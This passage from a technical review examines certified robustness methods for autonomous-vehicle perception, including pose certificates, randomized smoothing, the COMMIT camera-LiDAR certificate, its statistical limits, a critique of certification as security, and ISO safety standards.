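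Santa Cruz and colleagues also certify detection. Their method renders the target at the poses within the certified error of the estimate and reports the target if one rendering matches the image. To handle other objects in view, it divides the poses into regions and masks out the pixels that the target cannot cover from each region. They ran this on 1,320 real camera frames with 27 regions, all within a range of 20 cm in each of two directions and about 11° in one angle. The pose network takes about 4 milliseconds per frame for all 27 regions.

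The detection proof has the same gap as the pose bound. It assumes a grid so fine that every possible image of the target appears at some grid pose, which no value of L₁ can ensure. Accepting a few mismatched pixels would make the method less likely to miss the target but more likely to mistake something else for it.

### Why a car is harder than a road sign

A slow-vehicle sign has standard dimensions, and nine corner points describe it completely. Cars come in thousands of shapes, with curved bodywork, reflective windows and wheels that turn. Some parts of a car also block the view of others, so its image is not just a flat pattern seen at an angle.

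If a car's size is unknown, even a better algorithm cannot determine its distance from its apparent width alone. From behind, a car 1.8 m wide at 10 m has the same apparent width as one 2.0 m wide at 11.1 m. A certified set of poses would have to include both distances unless the system could recognise the car's model or measure the distance with LiDAR. *Perception with Guarantees* can allow for uncertain geometry, but the set of possible poses then grows.

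Both methods for known targets also assume that the whole target is visible, but cars in traffic regularly hide one another. Neither these two methods nor the pixel bounds for a moving camera handle laser scans.

For fixed objects beside or on the road, the methods have an advantage over COMMIT because they can produce a guarantee about the image the camera has just taken, without knowing the true pose. COMMIT certifies scenes in advance, in a simulator that supplies the true box.

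### Certificates against tampering with both inputs

Wang, Fu and colleagues describe *MMCert* (2024) as the first certified defence for multi-modal models, which take several kinds of input. This does not conflict with COMMIT's claim to be the first for camera-LiDAR fusion, because the two guarantees cover different changes. MMCert's guarantee covers attacks that change a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, 3D points or video frames, to any value.

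One method runs the model on a random selection of elements from each input, repeats this, and takes the most frequent answer. If a selection contains none of the elements that an attack altered, the model's output for that selection does not change.

In one test, the model uses a colour image and a depth image to mark which pixels show drivable road. Each image has 375 × 1,242 = 465,750 pixels, of which the method keeps 9,000 from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image. If an attacker alters ten pixels in each, a random selection misses all 20 with probability

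(1 − 9,000/465,750)¹⁰ × (1 − 1,000/465,750)¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

The attack can change at most 19% of the votes on any pixel's label. With only two labels, the winning label needs about 70% of the votes to be guaranteed. If the attacker alters 32 pixels in each image, the attack can change up to half of the votes, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

A pose change alters far more pixels. If the 1,242-pixel-wide colour image in this road test covers 80° horizontally, a car 1.5 m high and 10 m away is about 110 pixels tall. Moving it sideways by one pixel can change about 220 pixels along its left and right edges alone. COMMIT's certificates do not cover an attacker who sets ten pixels to arbitrary values, because no pose of the car produces such an image.

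The method also allows the two inputs to contradict each other, which COMMIT rules out by using one pose for both sensors. Wang and colleagues found that it helps to keep fewer elements from the input that the attacker can alter more. In their other test, on recognising emotions from video and sound, they certified correct answers in more than 40% of cases when an attacker could alter eight frames of each. An earlier method for single inputs, applied by joining both inputs into one list, certified none. Neither test involves boxes around objects.

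The method of Zhou and colleagues covers point clouds in which every point may shift by up to a small distance. It sorts the points into overlapping groups according to their role in the object's shape, classifies each group separately and takes a majority vote. Such a guarantee doesn't transfer to pose either. When a car 4 m long and 2 m wide turns by 30°, its corners move by about 1.16 m. To cover this turn, the guarantee would have to let every point shift that far in any direction, and the points could then form almost any shape.

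### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what may change and what one knows about it in advance.

| What may change | Suitable method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast or blur | noise on the parameter | a formula for the change |
| Angle of a whole photograph | pixel noise with proved distances | a limit on how fast pixels change |
| Angle of an isolated point cloud | noise on the angle | all points of the object |
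| Camera angle or position, small network | pixel bounds and a verifier | focal length; for displacement, a flat scene |
| Position relative to a sign or runway | certified set of poses | exact shape and a clear view |
| A few pixels or points, at will | voting on random selections | a limit on their number |
| Pose of the car ahead, camera and LiDAR | COMMIT | a simulator and the fine partition assumption |

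As of December 2026, no other published method appears to certify camera-LiDAR detection against pose changes. Someone who needs a deterministic proof would have to use a much smaller network or a simpler task.

When two methods suit a task, the choice usually depends on the size of the network. Smoothing works with any network that can be run thousands of times, and Li and colleagues applied it to images of 224 by 224 pixels. The deterministic verifier had difficulty with small traffic-sign networks, but its proofs have no sampling error, and on the road the network runs only once per image.

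Certificates from different methods do not simply add up, because each type of smoothing produces a different detector. A certificate for brightness and one for pose would apply to two different systems. But one could add both kinds of noise to the same detector. If each noisy copy of the input also receives a random brightness with standard deviation σb, a brightness change of up to b enters the normalised distortion as one more term:

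ε = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp² + b²/σb²)

If the pose step contributes a distortion of 0.5, and b = 0.1 and σb = 0.2, the total is 0.71. The guarantee then uses the 24th percentile of the noisy scores instead of the 31st, and the number of detector runs stays the same.

An error in the calibration angle between camera and LiDAR could count toward the distortion in the same way, because rotations about one axis add up exactly and the software can vary its own stored calibration at random. With noise of 2°, an error of up to 1° would contribute 0.5. This would cover one of the faults that COMMIT leaves out, as long as the detector still finds the car when its calibration is off by several degrees.

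## Judging what a certificate covers

Adding noise terms can broaden what a certificate covers, but the certificate still holds only under the conditions of its proof. A summary such as "100% certified detection for turns of up to 30°" omits most of those conditions.

### One certificate in full

FocalsConv has a confidence certificate in all 62 rotation scenes. For one of them, the complete statement is:

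> The sensor car is at point 15 of the virtual map Town01, with a blue car at a fixed distance ahead, buildings nearby and no pedestrians. For every yaw of the blue car from −30° to 30°, CARLA renders an image of 64 by 87 pixels and a point cloud. From each pair, the smoothed version of one particular FocalsConv network, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 on both inputs, outputs some vehicle box with a confidence of at least 0.8.

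The statement has 95% confidence and depends on the fine partition assumption holding for steps of 0.1°. The last sentence of an IoU certificate would instead be that the smoothed box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the blue car's true box.

### Changing one condition at a time

A photograph of a blue car on a real street would have different pixel values from the rendering, even if the car stood in exactly the same pose. At σ = 0.25, the proof covers an image difference of at most 0.59. If the photograph differed from the rendering by ten grey levels in every colour value, the difference would be √16,704 × 10/255 ≈ 5.1, more than eight times the limit. The detector might still find the car in the photograph, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

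The sensor car also stands still in the certified scenes, so the background never changes. If the car were driving at 50 km/h, it would move about 0.7 m between two LiDAR scans, and the background would change slightly with every frame.

A different vehicle needs its own certificate. Huang and colleagues vary the colour of the car ahead, but they list no other body shapes, such as vans or lorries. Even a new colour is too large a change for the proof to cover. At a distance of 10 m, the rear of a car covers about 57 pixels if the camera has a 90° field of view. Repainting it from blue to red might change two of the three colour values in each pixel by 0.5, which gives an image difference of 5.3. The same calculation applies to a car painted to deceive the detector. A fusion detector's LiDAR does not rule out such an attack. Cheng, Choi and colleagues attack fusion detectors through the camera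 alone in *Fusion Is Not Enough*.

Rain poses another difficulty because raindrops fall at random, while the method requires that the same parameters always produce the same sensor data. One could fix a single pattern of drops in the simulator and certify every yaw with that pattern. A certificate for all possible patterns would need parameters for the position of every drop. Certifying many random patterns separately and reporting the share that pass would be more practical.

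The certificate does not cover a car that is partly hidden by another object, or one that is both turned and farther away. Covering either case would need a second parameter, which has the drawback already described.

A tampered sensor can produce data that no pose of the car would produce, so robustness to tampering needs a different kind of certificate, such as the one by Wang and colleagues.

The certificate covers only the smoothed detector. The smoothed MVX-Net has a confidence certificate for turns of up to 25° in all 62 scenes. In 60 of those scenes, Huang and colleagues found an angle at which the original, unsmoothed MVX-Net had a confidence below 0.8.

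### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence means that each scene has at most a 5% chance of getting a false certificate, not that the detector works at 95% of angles or on 95% of roads. Across 62 scenes, this allows an average of about three false certificates. The average can be that high only if the detector fails in all 62 scenes, and then about 59 would get no certificate.

FocalsConv received a certificate in every scene. If it really failed in two of them, the chance that both would still get certificates is at most 0.05² = 0.25%, assuming independent noise, so more than one false certificate is unlikely. CLOCs has IoU certificates in 33 scenes and none in the other 29. If the 5% limit holds for each scene, which for IoU requires the correction for 14 limits, at most one or two of the 33 could be expected to be false.

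Someone who wants 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct can divide the failure probability by 62 as well as by the number of intervals. With ε = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, this only moves the certified score from the 254th lowest to about the 241st.

### Why a live frame gets no certificate

To certify a rotation scene, the method needs 601 versions of the same moment, each with the car ahead at a different angle. A simulator can render them all, but a car on the road has only one recording, with the other car at an unknown angle. The IoU certificate also requires the true bounding box, which the detector is meant to estimate.

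Ordinary smoothing could certify the current frame against any sufficiently small change in the sensor data, but the guarantee would soon stop applying. The distance tests use intervals 1 cm wide. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the car ahead crosses one interval every 0.7 milliseconds, and 69 by the next LiDAR scan 50 milliseconds later.

One could try to build a three-dimensional model of the street from the live data and render the other poses from it. The certificate would then apply to the rendered images, including any estimates of surfaces that the sensors could not see.

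The method is therefore a check to run before deployment. Engineers can use it to compare two designs or to find the angles at which a design is weakest. They would have to repeat it after every update that changes the network, because the old certificates apply only to the old network.

### What 62 scenes reveal about others

A certified rate describes only the tested scenes. Extending it to other scenes requires an assumption about how the tested ones were chosen. If the 62 scenes were independent random draws from a larger collection, and all of them passed, then we could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of that collection would pass (0.05^(1/62) ≈ 0.95).

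The 62 scenes are not independent, because they share 15 locations. If scenes at the same location always passed or failed together, the sample would amount to 15 draws, and the guaranteed share would fall to 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 82%. For a certified rate near 50%, such as CLOCs', the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points.

Even these figures apply only to Town01, with the same kinds of car and surroundings. More scenes from Town01 would make the estimate more precise, but the estimate would still not apply to a motorway in snow.

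Showing that failures are rare requires far larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scene in 10,000 fails, about 30,000 independent scenes would all have to be certified. At 600,000 runs per scene and 20 runs a second, this would take one processor 28 years. Many processors could share the work, but someone would also have to create 30,000 sufficiently different scenes.

### From a good box to safe braking

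A self-driving car usually brakes in response to several frames rather than a single one. Tracking software links the boxes from successive frames and estimates each vehicle's speed, and the prediction and planning software then uses these estimates.

An IoU certificate for every pose still allows serious errors in estimated speed. At an IoU of 0.5, the box for a car 4 m long may be 1.33 m too near in one frame and 1.33 m too far in the next. If the frames are 0.05 seconds apart, this 2.67 m jump produces a speed error of 53 m/s. Even over half a second, the error could be 5.3 m/s. Such jumps are unlikely, since neighbouring poses produce similar smoothed boxes, but the published certificate does not rule them out.

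A constant error can also be dangerous. Suppose a stationary car is 10 m ahead, and its box is always 1.33 m too far away but still meets the IoU threshold. If the car behind brakes at 8 m/s², starting at the last moment the measured gap allows, it hits the stationary car at about 17 km/h.

Trajectory prediction can magnify small position errors. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) altered a vehicle's recorded past path to mislead a predictor of its future path. On recordings from German roundabouts, changes of at most 0.25 m raised the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. An IoU certificate at 0.5 allows position errors five times that 0.25 m limit. But a detector's errors are not normally chosen to mislead the predictor, so they would probably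 have a smaller effect.

Schumann and colleagues then averaged the predictions over 20 noisy copies of the past path. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, both in training and in use gave the best results against small attacks. This reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 m. With four times as much noise and no noisy training, the error under attack was 10.6 m, about twice the error without smoothing. These are test results, and Schumann and colleagues leave certified guarantees to future work.

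Averaging is also a problem when a driver has two options. A car waiting to turn left may go before the oncoming vehicle or let it pass, and the average of the two paths matches neither. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, therefore group similar predictions and average only within each group. The smoothed predictor then picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen.

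The test used 200 situations from a driving simulator. The oncoming vehicle went if the predictor gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. Both vehicles went in 2.5% of cases with grouping, 7.5% with ordinary averaging and 16.5% with averaging after outliers were removed. Part of the improvement comes from greater caution, since a vehicle that always waited would have a rate of 0%. A fair comparison would also include how often the vehicle goes under each method.

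Figueiredo and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that a prediction stays within given regions when the input changes slightly. They applied the method to a simulated drone flying around obstacles. In one set of 100 flights, the drone crashed 10 times with grouping, 36 times without smoothing and 41 times with averaging after removing outliers. The guarantee covers each control decision separately, so it does not limit the number of crashes over a whole flight.

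A detector's certificate could in principle be combined with a predictor's, if the first limited the errors in the positions that the predictor receives and the second covered errors of that size. But the combined guarantee soon becomes too weak. If each of ten past positions can be off by 0.2 m both lengthwise and sideways, the total error can reach 0.2 × √20 ≈ 0.89 m, which is about 3.6 times the standard deviation of position noise set at 0.25 m. If 99% of noisy predictions fall within a certain region when the positions are exact, the shift rule guarantees only Φ(2.33 − 3.58) ≈ 11% when the positions have errors of this size.

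### Does certified robustness imply security?

Huang and colleagues describe pose changes as attacks, in which an adversary picks the worst pose in the range. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure and may even make it less secure.

They argue mainly that a certificate shows that an output is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker may already have altered the input, and the altered version can have its own certificate. Researchers avoid this problem in their papers because they know the correct class of every test image, but a deployed system has no such labels. Likewise, the true boxes that *COMMIT* needs are available only in the simulator.

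Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover. For example, they say ordinary certificates against small pixel changes are unlikely to cover rotation and displacement. *COMMIT* fills part of that gap, but an attacker could instead paint the car, which its certificate does not cover.

Certificates can also help attackers narrow their search by showing where no attack can succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. The separate bounds for each angle in *COMMIT* would show an attacker which angles to try first. But secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the results, and the errors in the published tables show that such checks are needed.

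Cullen and colleagues' last concern is how people understand words such as "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified against attacks may neglect other protection, and the certificate then becomes what they call "security theater".

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but think that a false sense of safety could outweigh the benefit. Defenders of certification can also argue that it is still a research subject for specialists, who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers and customers will read the claims too, and may not know what the mathematics leaves out.

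A stronger argument for certification is that a proof remains valid when someone invents a better attack. Defences that rely on testing alone have often failed against the next attack, as Cullen and colleagues themselves describe. For this reason, Yin and colleagues call certification one of the most promising defences in their review of certified robustness for driving perception. They expect that certified defences for fusion models may resist attacks on several sensors with a certified accuracy above 60%. *COMMIT*'s best certified IoU rates over the widest ranges are lower, at 53% for rotation and 48% for distance, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

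The critique is strongest against the claim that *COMMIT* protects a car from attackers, and weaker where nobody is trying to deceive the detector. A driver turning at a junction is not trying to exploit a gap in the proof, so a certificate for the relevant angles removes a real source of doubt if the simulation is accurate.

In *COMMIT*'s IoU results, an input may lack a certificate only because the bound is loose, and the same may be true for MVX-Net. These results are therefore an exception to Cullen and colleagues' other suggestion, that the only reliable information a deployed system gets from certification is that an input has no certificate.

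### Where a certificate could fit in safety standards

A car with no broken parts can still fail to detect a turned vehicle. This hazard falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2022. ISO (2022) defines the aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which include poor specification as well as poor performance. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and monitoring after release, and it requires an evaluation of the remaining risk. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers failing to detect a car that happens to stand at an awkward angle, but not a hacked camera.

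The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build an assurance argument, a structured case that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The final draft has sections on types of evidence, the definition of the input space, metrics and thresholds, and virtual versus physical testing. ISO has listed the specification for revision since February 2026.

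A *COMMIT* certificate could support one narrow requirement in such an argument, for example that the detector finds a car straight ahead at every distance from 10 to 15 m in a given set of simulated scenes. The manufacturer would still need to show that this range is relevant to the hazard and that the rest of the system brakes in time.

Relying on simulated certificates for real streets would also require evidence that the simulation resembles the road. Researchers could put a real car on a turntable, record it at many angles, and compare the smoothed detector's output on those recordings with its output on matching renderings. Close agreement would make it more reasonable to rely on the certificates, but would not prove that they hold on real streets.

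### Questions to ask about a certificate

- Will the car run exactly the detector in the certificate, including its noise and its current weights?
- Do the certificates for confidence and for IoU belong to the same detector, and to the same scenes?
- Which poses does the range leave out, and how often do they occur on the road?
- What does the proof assume about poses between the rendered ones, and has anyone checked this for both sensors?
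- Does the stated confidence apply to each scene or to all of them together?
- How many independent locations do the scenes come from, and who chose them?
- How does the detector perform on real recordings of the same poses?
- How large an error in position or speed does the threshold allow, and can the planner cope with it?
- Can an outsider repeat the calculation?
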